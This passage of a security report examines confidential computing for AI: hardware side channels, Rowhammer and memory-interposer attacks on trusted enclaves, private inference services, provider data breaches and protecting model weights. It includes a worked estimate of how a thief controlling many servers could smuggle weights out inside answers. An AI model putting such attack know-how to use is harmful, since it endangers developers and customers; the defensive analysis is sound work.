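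Renting a separate GPU does not fully solve the problem either. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that two GPUs in one server can still compete for the server's main memory. A tenant who repeatedly times his own memory reads can see when a neighbour's model starts and finishes an answer. Across five models, answer lengths estimated this way had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the real ones. Because some models refuse briefly and answer at length, the tenant could also detect refusals, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

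The attack works only while the neighbour's model is constantly moving data to main memory, which may happen when the model doesn't fit on the GPU. It failed on about a third of newly started models, and one common commercial setup, with short bursts of traffic, did not leak measurably. Encryption would not help, because the attacker never looks at the data. Song and colleagues reduced the attacker's success to chance by placing tenants on separate memory controllers, or by making the transfers touch a similar range of memory whatever the model was doing.

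Rowhammer attacks threaten a model's accuracy. Reading one row of a memory chip many times in quick succession can disturb the electric charge in nearby rows and flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. In 2025, GPUHammer became the first attack to do this to a GPU's memory, and it degraded the accuracy of models stored there.

In a common 16-bit format, which stores a number as a fraction and an exponent, flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by 65,536. This single flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can make its contribution far larger than everything else the layer computes.

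Nazaraliyev and colleagues list several successors to GPUHammer. GPUBreach and GeForge flip bits in the GPU's address tables to gain extra privileges. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, is the usual defence, but GPUThor produced exploitable flips even on GPUs that had it. These attacks began with GDDR memory, found mainly in graphics and workstation cards. The H100 uses a different type, so the results do not automatically apply to it.

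| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What was lost | Maker's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | The memory wires and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other secrets | Out of scope (Intel and AMD) | None for existing chips |
| DDRop | The memory wires, hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | Freshness; on Intel TDX, also secrecy and honest reports | Both makers already excluded such attacks | Intel's optional mode blocks part of it |
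| Skyfall | Hypervisor | None | Processor state, including a disk key | AMD accepted the flaw | Microcode in August, firmware planned for November |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | A graphics card or similar | Secrecy, integrity and honest reports | AMD accepted the flaw | Security firmware in August, wider update planned for December |
| PAGE404 | A share of the same GPU | None | Which model is running, and text length | Not a security issue (NVIDIA) | Proposals only |
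| Shared-memory timing | Another GPU in the same server | None | Answer length and refusals | – | Separate memory controllers, or uniform transfers |
| GPUHammer | A program on the GPU | None | Accuracy of the model | – | Error correction, though GPUThor got past it |

### Do physical attacks count?

The makers of these processors say they never promised to stop tampering with the memory wires. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to an earlier attack.

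Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It cites a 2021 paper that already set this limit, and it does not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Almost a year before DDRop, that statement also covered a possible replay attack reported by the security company Fortanix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that this newer attack did not change its position.

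The researchers answer that customers buy the technology to protect themselves from the cloud operator, who owns the building and can open any server in it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes an earlier description of TEEs as separating "who runs the chip" from who secures it, so that the cloud provider cannot see the computation. Chuang and colleagues likewise point out that the makers rely on the operator to guard the server, even though many applications use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator.

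Both sides describe the products accurately, but the makers' position leaves a large gap in the promised protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks by the operator unviable. If equipment is the main cost, an attack using a $159 circuit board is cheap enough to defeat that aim.

The makers' best defence is that using the equipment is harder than buying it, because someone has to get into the data centre, open a running server and avoid being reported by colleagues. The Ritual employee quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on confidential computing. She thinks removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad aim, and that the technology is for making forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. A cloud company has a lot to lose if one whistleblower reveals that it steals from customers. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list orders from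 law enforcement among the ways to get an interposer installed, along with corrupt technicians and tampering during delivery.

### What this means for different customers

A hospital that rents from a large cloud company and worries mainly about curious staff and other tenants still gains a lot from confidential computing. An administrator without physical access to the machine cannot install an interposer but might be able to use Mior or Skyfall, so the hospital should refuse any machine whose attestation shows that its firmware lacks the fixes.

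An AI developer who wants to put valuable weights in other companies' data centres is in a weaker position. The interposers cost no more than $1,000, the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. The access and skill are harder to obtain, but a criminal group with an insider could plausibly have both, and it would need to steal the weights only once.

Some networks, mostly blockchain ones, have let anyone contribute a server as long as it passes attestation. The owner may keep the server at home and take as long as needed to attach an interposer, so attestation alone now proves very little. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

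A customer who fears a government has to consider the operator and the chip maker together. In 2023, according to the post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid recipients to disclose the demand. The post argues, with some speculation, that a government could compel the cloud company to intercept data and the chip maker to supply the keys. This fits with CENSUS's finding that Intel can derive the keys that certify its processors' attestations.

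Using several operators makes it easier for an auditor to detect a false result, but it also increases the risk that a developer's secret is stolen. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. If four operators run the same test and the auditor compares their results, a false result goes unnoticed only if all four are dishonest and agree on it, which has a probability of at most about 0.0006%. But if the developer gives all four the model's weights, the chance that at least one operator is dishonest and can steal them rises from 5% to 18.5%.

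### Restoring replay protection

The most direct repair for TEE.fail and DDRop is to let the processor recognise old data. Intel's original SGX for desktop machines had this protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped it when raising the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

An integrity tree provides the protection by giving every small block of memory a counter, which increases with each write and is used to encrypt the block. A tree of hashes, similar to a Merkle tree, protects the counters, and its root stays inside the chip, where no interposer can reach it. Suppose the entry that allows the nurse access has counter 8. When the hospital withdraws access, the processor writes the new entry with counter 9 and updates the root. If an interposer discards the write, the processor reads back a block that matches counter 8 instead of 9 and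 rejects it. If the attacker also discards the updates to the counters in memory, the counters no longer match the root.

The counters also make TEE.fail much harder, because the same data looks different each time the processor encrypts it.

Large memories make the tree expensive. Take blocks of 64 bytes and a tree in which each node covers eight items below it. Protecting 512 megabytes requires eight levels, and protecting a terabyte requires twelve. If each node is as large as a block, the tree takes up

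1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the size of the data, or about 146 gigabytes for each terabyte. The processor can keep the upper levels in its cache, so it will not have to check all twelve every time, but some reads will still need several extra trips to memory. A language model reads its weights over and over, so slower memory could reduce its speed noticeably.

Owners of existing servers cannot install this repair because, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, available on recent Xeon processors, helps against attacks that make two addresses point to the same memory. It does not guarantee that the data is current, since an old block with its old check code still passes the check.

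### Guards and registers of machines

Until new chips arrive, customers have to rely on people to keep interposers out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. These measures should stop almost any outsider, but a technician with a legitimate reason to open a server is much harder to stop. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that two people must be present could help, but all would add to the operator's costs.

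The customer also has to know that her machine is in such a building, which an ordinary attestation report does not establish. According to the post, someone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine in a basement, and the report would look the same as one from a Google data centre.

Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that the virtual machine is running in its cloud, but its attestation is harder for outsiders to check. When the post appeared, Google offered signed statements for a restricted service that runs containers but not for its standard confidential virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on one for those. Amazon's Nitro attestation includes the company's signature, but the post does not count Nitro as a hardware TEE because it lacks memory encryption.

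Two more general schemes are at an early stage:

- **Platform Ownership Endorsement**, from Intel, lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Any hosting company could use it, so customers would not depend on the three largest clouds. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.
- **Proof of Cloud**, a joint project of several companies, sends human witnesses to confirm that a processor is at a particular provider. It works without the operator's signature, but somebody has to verify every processor individually, which is impractical for a large data centre.

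A customer can also keep her own list of approved processors and release keys only to those. This stops an attacker who has taken a key from a server at home, because that server's processor is not on the list, but it does not stop an insider who attaches an interposer to a server with an approved processor.

All these schemes put the operator back into the trusted computing base, at least for physical security. One reader of the post asked whether it meant that TEEs do not work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that guarded buildings close the gap that the interposer attacks exploit, but conceded that the threat from governments remains. A customer who accepts this still trusts the operator with less than she would on an ordinary server.

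### Revoking stolen keys

If somebody steals a server's attestation key, the chip maker can revoke the key's certificate, and customers who check the revocation list will reject any report signed with that key. An operator can also reset a server to give it a new identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one.

A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft. A passive interposer leaves no trace in the server's software, and a careful thief would not publish the key. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. Revocation is even less useful against DDRop, because in that attack the genuine key signs a false report. Short-lived keys would limit the damage from a theft, but the attacker could steal the next key if the interposer were still in place.

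### Code that hides what it is doing

Programmers can prevent some leaks without waiting for new chips. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (May 2026) responded to another side channel by advising developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Code that follows this advice throughout is called data-oblivious.

Suppose a program has to return x if a secret bit b is 1, and y if it is 0. An ordinary program reads only the value it needs, so anyone who can observe the addresses learns b. A data-oblivious program always reads both and computes

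result = b · x + (1 − b) · y

With x = 7, y = 4 and b = 1, this gives 7 + 0 = 7. With b = 0 it gives 0 + 4 = 4. The program performs the same steps in both cases.

An oblivious lookup, which hides which row is read by scanning the whole table, is slow when the table is large. A language model begins by looking up a row of numbers for each token in the prompt, so the address of the row reveals the token. With 150,000 possible tokens and 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers in each row, an oblivious lookup reads about 1.2 gigabytes instead of 8 kilobytes. Cryptographic methods can hide the address with fewer reads, but they are more complicated and still much slower than a simple lookup.

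Many large models also send each token through only a few of their parts, and which parts are used depends on the text. Running every part would hide this choice, but it would take about 25 times as much computation for the largest model that FlashProve handles.

Oblivious code also has limits that more computing power cannot remove. An observer can still infer the length of an answer from the time it takes, unless the model always runs to a fixed limit. An observer can also see when values repeat, even if the code hides its addresses and timing. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key on AMD's chip from the encrypted values that the signing code wrote to memory, although that code was already constant-time.

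## Systems in use: private inference and the protection of model weights

A private inference service uses protected hardware to answer a user's prompt without letting the operator read it. The same hardware can also keep thieves from copying a model's weights. A break-in at one server may expose the prompts it processes that day, but a thief who copies all the weights has the model permanently.

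### How Apple's service handles a request

Apple has run Private Cloud Compute on its own chips since 2024. A request that is too demanding for the phone goes through these steps:

1. The phone receives attestations from several servers and checks that the measurement of their software appears in Apple's public log.
2. It encrypts the request with those servers' public keys. Apple's other machines, such as the ones that distribute traffic, can pass the request on but cannot read it.
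3. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, so Apple does not learn the phone's internet address.
4. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

At most cloud companies, engineers can log in to a faulty server and inspect it. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's explanation of why its own engineers can't: the servers have no remote command line, cannot switch on developer mode and lack the usual debugging tools. Engineers get only the logs and statistics that Apple chose in advance, which presumably makes some faults much harder to trace.

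Willison (2024) was most impressed by Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build. Apple also released a research environment for the Mac. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can use it to inspect releases, check that the public log is consistent and start the server software themselves.

Researchers can therefore search the software for code that saves prompts, but they cannot inspect the chips in Apple's data centres. Apple designs those chips, certifies their keys and runs the data centres. It has an outside observer monitor the certification, which makes it harder to add a fake server undetected, but users still depend heavily on Apple. In June 2024, before the service launched, Trail of Bits judged the design far better than many others, based on Apple's description of it.

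### Apple's software in Google's buildings

In June 2026 Apple announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware trust: Intel TDX on the central processor, confidential mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan chip as the root of trust. Google Cloud uses Titan to check each machine as it starts. NVIDIA confirms that the service uses its GPUs in confidential mode.

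Besides using confidential computing to keep out the host's software, Apple counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base and applies its rules on publication and staff access to them. This looks wise after the Mior and Skyfall attacks, which both need a malicious hypervisor, because an attacker would first have to get altered host software past Apple's checks.

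Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Like a customer's own list of approved processors, the ledger can help protect against keys stolen from machines elsewhere, but not against an insider with an interposer.

Other measures limit the damage from bugs. A separate process reads each incoming request first, so an attacker who exploits a flaw there does not immediately control the model server. Apple restarts the shared inference software after a short time, which should force an intruder to break in again. The attested keys are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine with no outside inputs, which makes them harder to steal. An attacker needs a stolen key to carry out the more difficult relay attacks on attested connections.

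At the announcement, Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview and publish the updated security guide and research programme later in the year.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere

The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute service in 2025. It found several flaws in the attestation code and a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses. The leak could have identified a user under some conditions. NCC Group concluded that Google had limited the risk to user data well, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data.

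Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing on Azure in 2024, starting with a speech-recognition model. A key-management service releases the decryption key only to attested machines, and a ledger records the software that Microsoft has approved.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, added an encrypted tier to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a separate deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encrypted tier costs no more than the standard version and that every answer comes with an attestation report. Intel's attestation service holds the reference values.

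| Service | Protected hardware | What outsiders can inspect | What outside reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips; Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google's data centres | Every production build | A strong design, in a review before launch |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs with protected CPUs | A technical description | A timing leak and attestation flaws |
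| Meta's AI processing for WhatsApp | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | A log of approved measurements | Reports that an attacker could replay, and settings outside the measurement |
| Microsoft's confidential inferencing | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | A ledger of approved software | – |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | Intel or AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | Attestation reports; the source code is only planned | – |

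Cohere's director of serving inference overstated the protection when he told Kerner that nobody, including Cohere and the cloud provider, can see customer data. He also said that the processor's internal state is protected, but two months later Skyfall extracted that state from AMD's confidential virtual machines. Until Cohere publishes its serving software, a customer who checks a report learns only that the machine is running what Cohere approved. Kerner could not establish whether the full check happens for every request or only when the machine starts.

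Companies that want to build their own private inference service can rent the components. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's open-source software for encrypting a prompt on the customer's computer so that only an attested server can decrypt it. For jobs that combine several parties' data, customers can have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestation. The encryption software relies on attested TLS, so a careful customer would ask how it prevents relay attacks.

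Even a correct attestation check can cover too little. Kang and colleagues audited six systems that run AI models in TEEs and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification passed although the model was not the one the customer expected, or nobody had checked the text-generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the attested CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

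### What zero retention was worth

Most AI providers offer zero data retention only as a contractual promise. HD Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that he and his colleagues at the security company Dragos tested how well providers kept this promise by planting decoys in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained unique web links and working passwords, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

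Between July and November, the decoys exposed intruders at three providers, none of which had noticed them. In the largest breach, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Real customers' prompts were passing through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the system.

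Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) describes a resale market that sends each request to the cheapest seller. Sellers, apparently private individuals on home internet connections, could turn on logging and keep the prompts. Some found the addresses of test servers in the prompts and tried to log in to them.

An unnamed Chinese AI lab extracted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests that carried a "no data collection" or zero-retention flag. Five days after the Dragos report, the Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had saved links from forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It switched the system off for those requests and deleted the saved links. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had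 otherwise reached third parties.

On November 22, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of these actions were precautionary. OpenRouter now wants evidence before it restores the status, and it is adapting the decoy test for regular use. Such tests can prove that somebody read a prompt, but they can't rule it out, because someone who steals a prompt might never act on the decoy.

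A request can also pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and each can read it in full. A customer's agreement with the first company does not necessarily bind the others. In Apple's design, the machines in between receive only encrypted data.

### A contract that failed

Notion, a workplace software company, used the inference provider Fireworks AI to analyse how customers used its chatbot. Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep the data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion as admitting that it learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept data anyway.

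On October 23, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted development machines for Fireworks, and reached those machines the next day. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the later timeline. Fireworks first told Notion on November 2 that the attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the stolen data might include customers' chats, and on November 8 it confirmed which data the attackers had taken.

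*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Fireworks AI breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the stolen chats had no label identifying who wrote them, but any passwords or client names pasted into them would still be exposed. Fireworks said that its inference service kept no data by default and was unaffected.

Private inference would have helped if the chats had existed unencrypted only inside an attested machine running code that discards them. The intruders found the data on development machines, so protecting the inference server alone would not have been enough.

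### Break-ins at protected services

Like Phala, NEAR AI sells TEE-based inference and had a security incident in November. Its customers include the AI assistant in the Brave browser. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, to run code on one of its servers. On November 8 the intruder could have observed the requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

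The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and chat histories from 18 older AI agents that ran outside the protected environment. The hardware could not have prevented the first part of the attack. SGLang has to read a prompt to process it, so anyone who controls SGLang can read the prompt too.

Miller points out that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, yet one of the three companies OpenRouter dropped was apparently a TEE provider. Three companies are too few to show that TEE services are worse, but the case suggests that buyers should ask about the serving software and the operator's other systems as carefully as they ask about the chip.

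People who cannot accept any of these risks can run a model on their own computer. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* reports that the cheapest machine Dragos suggested costs $6,950, and that Dragos thinks most teams should run models locally only for their most sensitive work.

### A national supercomputing centre

Universities and hospitals may also be able to use a public computing centre that they already trust more than a commercial cloud. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano runs Alps, a system with more than 2,500 nodes, on which researchers trained the open language model Apertus. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre has set aside about a dozen nodes for fine-tuning and running models, so that researchers don't have to move their data and models to commercial clouds.

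Users get "sandboxes", separate areas of a shared Kubernetes system where they can install what they like. This protects them from each other's mistakes, but the protection depends on the centre's software and administrators. For sensitive data, Conciatore and colleagues refer to privacy-preserving environments, cut off from outside networks, that the centre is still developing.

Cutting the network connection addresses a different threat from attestation. Without a connection, it is much harder for an outsider to get in or for data to get out, but the centre's own staff stay in the trusted computing base. That may be enough for a Swiss hospital that trusts the centre, but a foreign company with a secret model would probably want attested hardware as well.

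### Security levels for model weights

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft defined five security levels to match its five classes of attacker. A system at level 1 would probably stop an amateur, and one at level 5 a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The levels apply to a whole organisation, including its staff and buildings, so one poorly secured laptop with a copy of the weights can bring a company down to level 1, however secure its servers are.

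The study recommended some steps that developers could take fairly soon. They should keep weights in a few well-guarded places, cut the number of people with access, hire outsiders to attempt a theft, and use confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. For level 5 it called for more:

- physical limits on how fast data can leave the places that hold weights;
- special hardware that stores weights and lets people use the model without ever extracting them;
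- completely isolated networks for training and research.

RAND expected these to take years, probably with government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five classes of attacker in their 2026 study of know-how.

The Fireworks attack shows why the number of copies of a model's weights matters. According to Cornelißen, the intruders also took some Fireworks customers' incomplete model weights. These were on development machines at a cloud company, so an attested inference server elsewhere would not have prevented the theft.

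Official-sounding advice can also overstate what the hardware does. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide, cites a digital-asset company's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but DDRop refutes this claim.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

In May 2024 OpenAI published a list of six measures for protecting advanced AI. Three concerned hardware and buildings:

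- **Trusted computing for AI chips.** Weights should stay encrypted until they reach a GPU that has proved its identity, and only that GPU should be able to decrypt them.
- **Isolation of networks and tenants.** Sensitive systems should be able to work without an internet connection, and one customer's work should not leak to another's.
- **Physical security.** Besides guards and two-person rules, OpenAI suggested switches that cut off a data centre or wipe its data from a distance when somebody tampers with it.

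The other three were audits designed for AI companies, the use of AI in cyber defence, and overlapping controls with continued research.

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs meet much, but not all, of OpenAI's first request. The confidential virtual machine usually receives the model key, decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. A flaw in the CPU's protection or the virtual machine's software can therefore expose the weights before they reach the GPU, which OpenAI wanted to rely on.

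Anthropic's 2025 design, written with the company now called Irregular, tries to reduce the amount of software that handles secrets. Much of a serving system's work is accepting requests, grouping them and assigning them to chips, and most of that work does not require reading the prompts. In this design, a small loader program in a trusted virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chip. The rest of the system handles encrypted requests.

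A smaller program is easier to inspect and perhaps to verify formally. The design also allows for AI chips that have no confidential mode, which a protected CPU would control. This keeps out ordinary software on the host, but someone who can tap the connection between the CPU and the AI chip might still read the data.

### How long the weights would take to leave

If the weights occupy S bytes and a limit on outgoing data allows B bytes per second, copying them takes

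t = S / B

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, occupies one terabyte. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can compress the weights to four bits each, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size.

| Outgoing limit | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes per second, an ordinary fast link | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
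| 18 kilobytes per second | 643 days | 161 days |

The limit in the last row is about the lowest a busy server could work under. One B300 in the speed tests generated about 4,500 tokens per second, and a token is roughly four characters of English, so its answers come to about 18 kilobytes per second. Real services add formatting to every answer, so they would need a higher limit.

A large provider runs many servers, though, and its total limit has to allow for all their answers. A thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could have each one send a different piece of the weights in place of its answers, and so get the full copy out in about 15 hours, or the compressed copy in about four hours. Customers would notice if every answer turned to nonsense, so the thief would have to go more slowly or hide the data inside plausible text.

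The limit therefore works best where little data legitimately needs to leave, such as in a storage system or a training cluster. It also has to apply to every exit, including backups and maintenance connections. It does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and because it only delays theft over the network, it is useless unless someone is monitoring the traffic.

### What developers have deployed

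When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it reported using some of these measures: preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, and controls on which programs may run on staff computers. It expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time. These measures mainly protect weights from outsiders and insiders acting alone, and do not prove to customers that Anthropic cannot read their prompts.

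According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. More work would be needed before customers could buy the service and auditors could inspect it. Apple and Cohere have gone further in protecting prompts, but their choice is easier because Apple controls both the phone and the server software, and Cohere gives each customer a separate deployment.

A provider of the most capable models also has more reason to monitor what users do, since misuse could be more serious. Kerner reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its retention policy. NVIDIA moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred the use of Anthropic's models for proprietary cybersecurity work. Private inference with a safety filter inside the protected machine might win back such customers, but only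 if they accept what the filter reports.

### How experts rank the work

Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, sharing information about incidents came second, and rules for what AI agents may do came third.

The module is essentially the special hardware that RAND wanted for level 5. Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in comparable devices, which sign or decrypt data without revealing the key. But a key fits in a few dozen bytes, while a large model's weights fill the memory of several GPUs, which have to read them constantly. The module would therefore have to contain the computer that runs the model, or connect to that computer over a link that nobody can tap.

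Participants also ranked the work by cost-effectiveness, with quite different results. The top six places went to cheaper projects, such as a shared collection of security tools, specifications for the most demanding test attacks, and incident response plans. New hardware may be important but still be a poor use of additional funding.

The study has declared conflicts of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Irregular staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method and recommendations.

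The disclosure links Irregular's business to the recommendations on testing, audits, standards and public-private partnerships. It does not mention confidential computing, although Irregular worked on Anthropic's design. The conflict of interest seems weaker for confidential computing than for audits, which ranked seventh. The size of the group is a bigger reason for caution. It had a little more than 20 participants, so inviting a few different people could have changed the ranking.

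### Why confidential training lags behind

Protected inference often needs only one server, but training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly. Confidential mode interferes most with traffic between servers, so the 11% to 24% slowdown measured within a single server is probably a lower bound for such training. For a training run that costs $100 million, an 11% slowdown adds about $11 million, assuming that cost rises in proportion to time.

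Keeping all those machines running is probably harder than checking them. Checking a CPU and GPU takes about a second, and thousands of servers can do it in parallel. But when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automated tools dealt with nearly all of them, and three required significant manual work.

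Engineers and their diagnostic tools rely on traces, memory dumps and remote logins to find faults. Apple removed these from its servers because they can also reveal private data. Inference software can run without them if it has been stable for some time. A training team changes its code often, and every change alters the measurement, so somebody has to approve a new reference value before the machines receive the keys again. An outsider gains little from the attestation if the team can approve any change immediately, but the GPUs may sit idle if an outside auditor has to read each change first.

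Researchers also need to look at the data. When the loss suddenly rises, they may want to read the examples that caused it. A protected system could release only statistics agreed in advance, but these may miss the cause.

Developers often have little reason to accept these costs. A company that trains a model on its own data in its own building already trusts itself, and it can protect the weights with guards, network limits and strict access rules. Proof of how the model was trained would mainly benefit customers, regulators and rival states, who don't pay for the training. The tools for producing such proof are also immature. RAND lists AICert, which is meant to show which data and code produced a model, but warns that it was still unfit for production use in August 2025.

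Smaller jobs are more practical. Lugani and Narjala report that Google Cloud now supports H100 GPUs in Confidential Space, a service that lets several organisations train a model on their combined data without showing it to each other or to Google. A group of hospitals could fine-tune a model there today. They distrust each other and the operator, so the protection is worth paying for, and the job can fit on hardware researchers have already tested.
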